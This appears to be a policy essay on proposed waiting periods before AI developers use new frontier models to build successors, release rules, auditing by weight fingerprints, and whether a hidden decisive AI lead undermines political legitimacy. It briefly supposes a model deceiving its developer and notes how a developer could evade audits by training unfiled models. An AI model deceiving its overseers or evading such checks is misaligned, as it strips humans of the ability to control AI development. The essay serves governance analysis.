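Amodei wants Congress to impose a waiting period after training, during which a developer may not use a new model to build its successor. It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. It would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", and the developer would not have to release them. Amodei aims to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding.

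Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version on its own. It will not use any model that advances the frontier for research into making future models more capable until 14 days after training that model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the shorter period as a sign of the pressure on companies that must also satisfy investors. Amodei calls the policy an experiment and says the period may grow longer.

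The mathematician Häggström (2026) objects in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless his competitors do. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Together, the two policies would allow a model that the public cannot use to start work on its successor after two weeks, which is what Patel wants to forbid. Anthropic has been somewhat more cautious than its rule requires, because it has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

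Mythos shows how much the proposals differ. According to Amodei, Anthropic had trained a model of this class by February 2026 and opened it to the public in June. With a 14-day wait, the company could have used the model for research by early March at the latest, and with a 90-day wait by May. Under Patel's rule, it would have had to wait until September. In June the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access, so the rule would also have to specify whether the waiting period pauses when the government, rather than the company, withdraws a model.

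A workable law would also need to define clearly when a waiting period starts, since companies produce many versions of a model during training. In a scheme by annawang (2026), *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, the developer sends an auditor a hash of each version, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the weights. Staff may use that version only for safety testing until the wait ends, which takes 10 days at first and could rise to 90. The auditor can approve early use of a specific version in an emergency, such as when the developer needs it to stop a model that is already causing damage.

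### How much would waiting slow a developer down?

The AI Futures Project expects these measures to cause only a modest delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the project's computer model of how AI might automate AI research to estimate how much each measure would delay two milestones: AI that matches the best human researchers and can do all AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

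A wait of 60 to 90 days delayed the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout, delayed the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Anthropic has also postponed its next model's pretraining, the main and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks while its other research continues. Lifland's median estimate is that this postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

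All these figures are medians of wide ranges. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumed that the law would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to an AI model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same forecasting model to a later endpoint, artificial superintelligence. They estimated a delay of 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for Anthropic's 14-day wait. Because they used the same forecasting model, their agreement with Lifland does not show that it is right.

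Their explanation does not depend on the details. During the wait for the newest model, research continues with the previous one, which is only slightly worse. Häggström leaves this out of his rougher estimate. He assumes that six more generations of Claude separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, and that research stops completely during each 14-day wait, which gives a total delay of 6 × 14 = 84 days.

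In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrived could greatly reduce the risk. Neither version of his waiting period adds close to that much time in these simulations. In August, the AI Futures Project itself suggested a much longer waiting period, which would let companies use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier.

### A developer with a new model every four months

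A hypothetical developer finishes training a new model on the first day of January, May and September 2027, then needs two months to prepare each one for release. The table shows when each model could start to help with research.

| Model | Training ends | Public release | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait | Under Patel's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 January | 1 March | 15 January | 1 April | 30 May |
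| B | 1 May | 1 July | 15 May | 30 July | 29 September |
| C | 1 September | 1 November | 15 September | 30 November | 30 January 2028 |

With no rule, A would help with all the work on B. With a 90-day wait, it helps only in the last month, and under Patel's rule not at all. C gets three months of help from A and none from B. (The later dates would slip in practice, because slower research would delay the models themselves.)

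How much time this costs depends on how much better A is than the model before it. If the developer works at speed *s*₁ with the old model and *s*₂ with the new one, a wait of *W* days delays the next model by

*W* × (1 − *s*₁/*s*₂)

days, as long as the wait ends before the next model is finished. Suppose the developer works at twice the ordinary pace with the old model and 2.4 times with A. Model B then arrives about two days late with a 14-day wait and 15 days late with a 90-day wait. Under Patel's rule, the old model does all the work and B is 24 days late. If A doubled the developer's speed instead, the three delays would be 7, 45 and 75 days.

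Waiting therefore matters more when each new model is a big improvement and when models come faster. A developer with a new model every month would have to do its research with one at least three generations old. A fixed wait would also hold back the runaway progress that Ord describes, because it sets a minimum time before each new model can help improve the next. One feedback loop would remain, because the developer could still make its old model cheaper to run and so run more copies of it.

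For outsiders, the main difference between the last two columns is what they can see. With a 90-day wait and no duty to release, A starts work on 1 April whether or not anyone outside has heard of it. Under Patel's rule, rivals, officials and customers have three months to find out what A can do before it starts work.

### Too dangerous for the public?

Some models might help a user make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and a few users will keep trying until one of their requests gets past the safeguards. The people who told Axios that nobody could safely release certain models were partly worried about this. Patel replies that if a model is too dangerous to release to the public, it is also too dangerous to use for building its successor.

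His reply is strong if the danger is that the model deceives its developer, but much weaker if the danger is misuse by people, because a company can choose its own staff. A filter could therefore be adequate inside a company but far too weak outside it. Suppose a filter stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts to get help with a weapon. If outsiders make 10,000 attempts, about ten will succeed. If employees make ten attempts, the chance that any will succeed is about 1%.

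This does not defeat the rule, because the rule never requires anyone to release a dangerous model. The drawback is that developers can't use a model for research if it is safe with staff but not with the public. People who want AI research to slow down will have little objection to this.

The more serious worry is that Patel's rule would give companies a new reason to declare their filters good enough. A company that holds back a model now loses sales, and under the rule it would also lose research speed. Someone else would therefore need the power to block a release. Amodei's proposals would let the government block both releases and internal use. But if Congress passed both Patel's rule and Amodei's proposals, officials who blocked a company's release would also slow its research, and a president could use that power against a company he disliked.

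Ninety days of public use without trouble may also not prove much. AdamYedidia, who otherwise found Patel's essay very convincing, doubts that it would be strong evidence that a model is safe to use in building its successor. Patel suggests that released models might refuse to do frontier machine-learning research, so that foreign rivals could not use them for it during the wait. The public would then not see the model doing the work that worries him most. Users would still find many other faults, including some that appear only when a model works for a long time or when many copies work together, which annawang notes are hard to find in short tests.

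### Hostile states and rivals

Releasing a model also gives foreign developers something to copy. Lifland and colleagues see this as a reason to slow American companies down, because Chinese companies would then have less capable models to distil or steal. Patel's rule could have the opposite effect, since a developer in a hurry would release sooner to start the clock. Having the model refuse research questions would only partly help, because a rival could still distil its skill at coding and mathematics, which AI research depends on.

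How much releasing models would help China depends on what keeps America ahead. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, another Forethought paper, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, not a few months' lead in research. If so, Chinese developers who copied an American model could run far fewer instances of it than American developers could. Parrack considers several ways this advantage could shrink. For example, export controls on chips could fail, or China could pool its computing power when American companies could not. Either would make releasing models riskier.

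It is harder to say whether a release rule would calm the race between American companies. Brinton and Patel think the hidden gap makes the race more intense than it needs to be. But a release also shows rivals what is possible, as OpenAI's announcement of o1 did, and lets them catch up by distillation. A leader with competitors right behind it has less room to slow down. Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay very substantial because American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If he is right, compulsory release would change their positions less than if one company were a year ahead. No company has worked under such a rule, so these predictions are guesswork.

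### Releasing a weaker version

Developers could comply with the rule by releasing a less useful model than the one they keep. In Patel's example, a company could use Mythos for research once Fable, the version with safeguards, had been on sale for long enough. If the safeguards also stop Fable from helping with AI research, the public gets the model without the ability that lets a developer extend its lead. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard was already complaining about this kind of arrangement in June.

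Some difference between the internal and public versions of a model is unavoidable, because nobody proposes to sell the public a model that will help with weapons. The law would have to specify how large the difference may be. Otherwise, a company might release a much smaller model under the same name, or price the real one so high that almost nobody would buy it.

Fingerprints would help with the first trick, since an auditor could check that the version on sale matches one the company had filed. They would not be enough, however, because retraining a model to refuse fewer requests changes its weights and therefore its fingerprint. A rule based on ability avoids this problem. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), by elifland and romeo of the AI Futures Project, describes a version in which a company may use for research only models no more capable than those it had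 trained a set number of months earlier. Lawmakers could instead base the limit on the models the company had released by then.

Such a rule would need a reliable measure of ability and a fixed point of comparison. Without a fixed point, a company could move ahead in steps too small to count as a significant advance. Annawang's scheme compares each new version with the last model to complete its wait, so that small steps add up. Elifland and romeo rate limits on computing power as equally good or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because a limit slows research immediately while a lag does more in the long run.

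All of these rules depend on someone being able to tell what a company's models are doing. Auditors would have to separate AI research from other programming at a company that mostly does AI research. They would also have to know about every model, and a developer willing to break the law could train one without filing a fingerprint.

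## When does company secrecy about AI undermine political legitimacy?

Rules that make developers share models, file fingerprints or open their computing records rest on the assumption that the public has some claim on what a private company knows about its own research. Most companies would deny this. Drug makers and car makers routinely keep research secret, and few people think this wrongs anybody. An AI developer's secrets are different only if they protect a kind of power that those companies lack.

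Political legitimacy is, roughly, the right to rule. Enoch's *On Estlund's democratic authority* starts from the philosopher David Estlund's definition, under which a state is legitimate if it may issue and enforce its commands because of the process that produced them. This differs from authority, which is the power to give people a moral duty to obey. For example, a city might be entitled to tow a badly parked car even if the driver had no moral duty to park elsewhere. A general who seizes a country and governs it well still lacks legitimacy, because legitimacy depends on process.

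Philosophers usually ask about the legitimacy of states because people cannot easily opt out of living under one. The sociologist Max Weber defined the state as a compulsory organisation that claims the sole right to decide who may use force in a territory. A shop has no such power, so people rarely ask what gives it the right to set its prices.

### Can a company need legitimacy?

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *When the Market Was “Left”* and its companion lecture, *Private Government*, that government is much wider than the state. It exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying. John Adams used the word in this sense when he complained that the American struggle for independence had loosened "the bonds of government" over children, apprentices, students and slaves. Anderson sees the typical American workplace as a small dictatorship, in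 which the chief executive takes no orders, the staff elect nobody, and the usual punishment is dismissal.

Anderson says something is private from you if it is none of your business. You may have no right to know about it, no say in it, or no way to hold anyone accountable for it. A government is private when its rulers treat their rule as none of their subjects' business. States can be private governments too, as authoritarian ones are, and she calls making the state a public matter an achievement that took centuries.

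Anderson's argument is about employees, and an AI developer gives orders to its staff, not to the public. A developer that had automated its research would have fewer staff, so her argument would apply to fewer people as the company's power over outsiders grew. Covering those outsiders requires a broader idea of power.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and beliefs when they cannot do the same to you. It doesn't require giving orders. American courts use an algorithm called COMPAS to help decide whom to detain before trial. Lazar points out that the head of the company behind it could change decisions in dozens of places by telling engineers to adopt a different idea of fairness. Previously, nobody could have done that without going through legislatures or courts.

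Lazar asks what the powerful use their power for, how they use it, and who gave them the right. A good answer to the first question does not settle the other two. When people use power to govern and the stakes are high, he also requires publicity, meaning that a reasonably competent citizen must be able to work out whether they are using it properly and had the right to it. In his example, a town lets a computer secretly pick 100 litter constables and keeps no record of the choice. The next day none of them can prove they are constables, so Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give them any authority.

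Some philosophers argue that a government can be legitimate even if its citizens cannot tell, just as a bridge can be safe even if nobody has inspected it. Lazar answers that equality between citizens and rulers depends partly on what citizens can see, so people who cannot tell whether their rulers treat them as equals are not equals. Even if Lazar is wrong, citizens have little reason to trust that a government is legitimate when they cannot check.

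It is harder to show that a developer with a hidden lead governs anyone. Lazar's conclusion is conditional on people using AI systems to govern, and a model helping to build its successor in a data centre sets no rules for the public. But Lazar counts even the risk of wrongful interference as a loss of liberty, so power over others needs some justification before its holder uses it. It would be too late to ask for that justification once the developer's lead had become decisive.

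### When may powerful people keep secrets?

Immanuel Kant proposed in 1795 that a policy affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle could not survive publicity, though a policy that passes this test isn't necessarily right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that the test applies to the principle behind an action, not to every detail. For example, police have to keep the date of a mafia raid secret, but they can announce that they carry out surprise raids.

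The result of Kant's publicity test depends on how the principle is worded, and Kant gives no guidance on wording. "We keep valuable research confidential" passes easily, but "We will hide our lead until no government can stop us" fails because announcing it would make governments act at once. The legal philosopher David Luban suggests that such a failure shows injustice only if the people who would block the plan have good moral reasons to block it. Voters who want to remain able to remove their rulers have such a reason, while a rival who wants to copy a training method has a much weaker one.

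Kant's test also works badly against someone already too strong to stop. He wrote that a ruler with irresistible power could openly threaten rebels with death, because publicity would not frustrate his plan. A developer with a decisive lead could announce its intentions just as safely, so the test is useful only while other people can still respond.

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick defended almost the opposite view. As a utilitarian, he judged actions by the happiness they produce, and he thought some actions might be right only if nobody heard of them. He added that people who held this opinion should keep it fairly secret too. A developer's leaders could reason the same way if they were convinced that they would use a hidden lead for everyone's good and that publicity would ruin the plan.

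In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that the principles governing a society's basic institutions must be ones people could live by while everyone knew them and knew that others accepted them. He later argued that political power must be justified by reasons that citizens of different faiths and philosophies could reasonably accept. A chief executive's private confidence in his own judgement is not such a reason, because nobody else can assess it. But Rawls was writing mainly about constitutions and laws, so his argument applies to a company only if its power begins to rival theirs.

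Sissela Bok took a more practical approach in her book *Secrets*, from the early 1980s. She treated secrecy as neutral in itself, unlike lying, and thought people need some control over what others know about them. But when powerful people claim the right to conceal, Bok expected them to show why they need it and what safeguards they propose, and she thought they must remain accountable even if their reasons are good. She also warned that secrecy harms the judgement of those who keep secrets by cutting them off from criticism. This resembles Kokotajlo's fear that a small group would wrongly convince itself that its AI was safe.

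Thompson (1999) argues in *Democratic Secrecy* that citizens have to know about a policy to hold anyone responsible for it, but that some policies they would support fail if everyone knows about them. His solution is to let officials keep something secret if they have to, provided that the public can openly debate the decision to do so. He calls this "second order publicity about first order secrecy".

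Thompson's second condition is especially important because an official can always say that secrecy is necessary. Universiteit Leiden's *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026) gives the example of British ministers who refused to release Cabinet minutes about military action in Iraq, saying that effective Cabinet government depends on confidentiality. Many people may find that reason unconvincing, but they could argue with it because they knew that the minutes existed and why the government was withholding them.

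In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar Pozen (2010) calls a secret shallow if outsiders know that something is being kept from them but not what it is, and deep if they don't know there is anything to ask about. For example, a worker can ask what managers said about her performance in a closed meeting only if she knows the meeting took place. Pozen takes the distinction from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele and places government secrets on a scale between the two, according to how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it.

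### The company's case

Trade secrecy is lawful, and it encourages research, since companies would invest less if rivals could demand the results. In American law, information can be a trade secret if it is valuable because others do not know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even freedom of information laws commonly let officials withhold trade secrets.

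A company can also say that it owes the public no account of its research. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018), by the philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska, shows why this is a strong reply. One common argument for a right to government information is that officials act on behalf of citizens, who must know what is being done in their name. This doesn't apply to a company, which acts for its shareholders. The other common argument is that people have a human right to certain information they need to make their own choices, including information held by the institutions that shape their lives. Mokrosinska applies this argument only to governments. It could also answer the company's reply, but only if the company shaped people's lives as much as a government does.

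Disclosure can also do harm, for example by helping rivals speed up, as Anthropic's White argued to the British committee. This is a much stronger reason to keep methods secret than to keep the size of a lead secret. A rival that learns only that a competitor's research is moving at five times its old pace can do little with that fact except try harder. Disclosing the pace can still do some harm, as the o1 announcement showed, but the public needs to know the pace far more than it needs to know the methods.

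Finally, the freedom of buyers and investors to leave gives little protection against a hidden lead. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz appealed to a similar freedom when they claimed that an employer has no more authority over a worker than a shopper has over a grocer, because either can end the arrangement. Anderson replies that this is like saying Mussolini was no dictator because Italians could emigrate. Her reply may be too harsh for customers, who can easily switch chatbots. But customers who cancelled their subscriptions would still live in a country where the company could overpower the government, as would people who had never heard of it.

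Lazar makes the related point that the data one user agrees to share with a digital service often reveals things about people who did not agree. He also argues that consent counts for little when refusing means giving up most of modern life. Investors are in a still weaker position to consent for others, since they stand to profit from the developer's lead.

### Four questions for three kinds of secret

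Together, these writers suggest four questions to ask about a secret. Whom does it affect? Can those people refuse? If they learn of it later, can they still undo the harm? And does anyone they can hold accountable, directly or through their representatives, know about it? The table gives short answers for three cases.

| | Ordinary trade secret | Published speed-up, evidence withheld | Undisclosed decisive lead |
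|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it affect? | Rivals and customers, slightly | Possibly everyone, if the speed-up continues | Everyone |
| Can they refuse? | Yes, by buying elsewhere or inventing their own method | Only by getting their government to act | No |
| Can they undo the harm later? | Mostly, since the loss is money | Probably, while the lead is modest | No |
| Does anyone accountable know? | Usually not | METR knows, but voters cannot remove its staff | At most a few people, who may gain from the secret |

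The more people a secret affects and the fewer of them can opt out, the more it matters whether they can undo the harm and whether someone accountable knows about it. A secret that affects few people, all of whom can walk away, needs little supervision. For example, if a developer finds a way to train models with a fifth less computing power and tells nobody, its rivals spend more on training than they might have, but they can look for the same method, and no public official needs to know.

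Anthropic's handling of METR's assessment is harder to judge. By Pozen's standard the secret is fairly shallow, because the public knows METR's estimate, the kinds of evidence Anthropic removed and the company's reason. This partly meets Thompson's condition that the public be able to debate the decision to keep a secret. But Anthropic made that decision alone, under a contract, and told people afterwards. The debate began only when a parliamentary committee objected.

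Byrne concedes that Anthropic has a case for not publishing the material, and that case is reasonable when research is moving at roughly twice its old pace and competitors are a few months behind. The company's refusal to show the evidence to an elected committee is much harder to defend, since MPs are not competitors. If a committee could read everything in confidence, this kind of secrecy would clearly be legitimate. It would undermine political legitimacy if research reached five or ten times the old pace and the company still showed the evidence only to assessors it had chosen, because it might soon be too late to correct a mistake.

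An undisclosed decisive lead in AI undermines political legitimacy. It is a deep secret, meaning outsiders don't know it exists, so they can't debate it or even ask about it. Learning about it later would not help, because by then nobody could restrain the developer that holds it.

On the republican view of freedom that Anderson describes, a developer's decisive lead wrongs people even if the developer never uses it. People lack republican freedom whenever they are subject to someone's arbitrary and unaccountable will. A king's favourites may be rich and comfortable, but they are not free in this sense, because he could throw them into a dungeon on a whim. A developer might object that it has not interfered with anyone, and the objection works if freedom means only the absence of actual interference. Lazar prefers to ask how likely interference is, but outsiders could not estimate that for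 a lead they did not know about.

The secret would also damage the legitimacy of the state. Voters would still choose a government and legislators would still pass laws, but only as long as the company tolerated this. Citizens would believe they were authorising the people who held power over them, when the greatest power belonged to someone they had never chosen. This could be true before anyone had attempted a power grab or broken any law.

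Nobody can name the date on which a lead becomes decisive, and the developer may not notice when it happens. This fits Lazar's view that legitimacy is a matter of degree, but a company still needs to know when to tell the public. In his AI Futures Project essay, Kokotajlo suggests settling this in advance. He wants chief executives to promise publicly not to develop AGI in secret, and companies to commit to publishing their best in-house results once their models reach a set score. Companies would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models they still use internally. Such promises would put Thompson's debate at the start, before any company had a large lead to protect, but nobody could enforce them without a law.

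### Good intentions and public-benefit charters

Kokotajlo used to think the best protection against a power grab was for good people to build AGI first. He now expects events to be so chaotic that even good people would be tempted to abuse their power. Lazar would object to their holding that power even if they resisted the temptation, because he thinks people have reason to overthrow a wise and kind dictator simply for being a dictator. Good intentions can affect how someone uses power, but they don't give anyone the right to hold it.

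Intentions can still justify a short delay. Lazar accepts that a valuable enough goal can sometimes excuse exercising power without proper authority, if no less objectionable means would achieve it. A developer that said nothing about a dangerous model for three weeks while hospitals repaired their software would have a good excuse. That excuse would end when the repairs were finished, and it would not cover using the model in the meantime to extend the developer's lead.

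Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's main business became one in October 2025. Under Delaware law, directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. This gives the board legal protection if it gives up profit to slow AI research or disclose that the research has sped up, which an ordinary board might hesitate to do.

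But the charter does not give the public the power to decide whether the board has struck the right balance. The law requires the company to report on the public benefit at least every two years, but only to shareholders. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty. Anthropic also has a trust that can choose a majority of its directors. The trustees hold no shares in the company, so they would be harder to tempt with money than ordinary directors, but voters cannot replace them either. A public-benefit charter therefore makes misuse of a lead somewhat less likely, but it does not make a hidden lead legitimate.

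### Is it enough to tell a regulator in confidence?

Lazar's account allows confidential oversight. He expects an army to explain its use of AI in a secure setting to representatives whom the public has entrusted with the task, but not to the enemy. The duty to explain is just as strong in that setting, though the audience is smaller. If a developer told a regulator how fast its research was moving, the regulator could answer to a legislature, and the legislature to voters.

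Confidential reporting to a regulator can make company secrecy legitimate only if the public knows about the reports and has had a chance to debate the arrangement. Mokrosinska argues that when a legislature defines the public's right to information, it also defines what officials may keep secret, so both come from the same democratic process. California's confidential risk summaries have this democratic backing, because lawmakers debated them in public and chose to keep them confidential. However, lawmakers made that choice before anyone outside the company knew that research at a leading developer had doubled in speed. Lazar compares uninformed authorisation to uninformed consent, which counts for little.

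Who knows the secret also matters. Pozen describes a deep secret as one that a small group of similarly placed officials keeps from everyone else, so telling a few people with different loyalties would do more to make a secret less deep than telling fifty more people in the same agency. Telling only the White House is the clearest failure, and telling a regulator whose head the president can dismiss is only a little better. Most of these writers would be satisfied with an arrangement that also informed members of the opposition and an independent inspector, and gave them the power to make the size of the lead public, even if the training methods stayed secret permanently.
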